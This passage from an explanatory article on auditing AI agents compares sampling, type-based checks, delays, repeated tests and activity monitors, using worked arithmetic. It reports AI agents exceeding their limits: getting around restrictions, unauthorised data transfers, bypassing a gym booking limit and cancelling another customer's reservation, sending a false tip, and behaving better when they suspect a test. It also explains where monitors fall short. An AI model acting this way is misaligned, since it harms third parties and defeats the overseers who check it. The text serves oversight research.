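Some monitoring results do come as rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of the model's responses and unauthorised data transfers in under 0.0002%. At those rates, 10 million responses could include up to 1,000 of the first and 20 of the second. These rates cover only what the monitors caught, so the true rates could be higher.

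### What auditors can do instead

An auditor needs more than a uniform sample when one action can be catastrophic. Suppose the agent takes 10 million actions in a year, one of them catastrophic, and any reviewer, human or automated, recognises 90% of catastrophic actions. 80,000 of the actions are marked in the log as irreversible, but the catastrophic one may be marked wrongly.

| Method | Chance of catching it if marked irreversible | Chance if marked reversible |
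|---|---|---|
| Read 3,000 random actions | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Read 3,000 random irreversible actions | 3.4% | 0% |
| Read all 80,000 irreversible actions | 90% | 0% |
| Have an automated monitor read all 10 million | 90% | 90% |

**Checking every action of a dangerous type.** At a minute each, one person working full-time could read all 80,000 irreversible actions in about eight months. To prevent harm, the check has to happen before the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and it kept live internet access off for its internal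 evaluations until it could confirm the tools were reliable. Checking by type also misses any dangerous action that looks like a safe type, such as an email containing a password.

A company can make some actions reversible or delay them, for example by keeping deleted data for a month or holding outgoing emails for a day. A reviewer who finds a bad action during that time can still prevent the harm, though the delay doesn't make finding it more likely. In Philadelphia, the spam label luckily kept the false tip away from detectives, which gave Anthropic time to find it before it did much damage. A one-day delay would not have helped, because Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Delays therefore work best combined with a check on every delayed action. Some actions can't wait, and others, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

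One test of a dangerous task is not enough, as Khurdi's agent study and a recent security test both show. After a software developer's AI agent got around the rules of a gym's booking system, the security firm Aikido recreated the situation with Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent bypassed the booking limit in nine of ten runs, and in two of them also cancelled another customer's reservation. A single run would probably have revealed the bypass, but if the agent cancels reservations in 20% of runs, an auditor needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a cancellation.

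Aikido knew what to test because the failure had already happened to someone. Repeating a test can't reveal a dangerous task that nobody has thought of, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Tests can also cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on during its hacking exercise, as was then its standard practice, and the model's actions affected real people.

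**Searching for failures.** A search can find cases that a random sample would almost certainly miss, as Anthropic's scans did. But someone has to decide to search, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, although the earliest break-in in its first disclosure dated from April. Fortune (2026) reports that a similar incident at OpenAI prompted the review. A search also gives no failure rate unless the searcher knows how likely each case was to be selected, as in importance sampling. Its results can still improve other methods. Anthropic describes its case studies of misbehaving agents as concrete anchor points that let evaluators measure similar failures.

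A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might detect a harmful plan even if the model's actions and written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic has such monitors, but said in December 2026 that they could not yet serve as a primary line of defence.

Monitoring an AI agent's internal activity can be useful as a second check. Suppose a check on the agent's actions misses 10% of catastrophic ones, and the monitor catches half of those missed. The two together then miss 5%. If the monitor misses the same actions as the first check, they still miss 10%. We can't tell which is true without examples of catastrophes that the first check missed.
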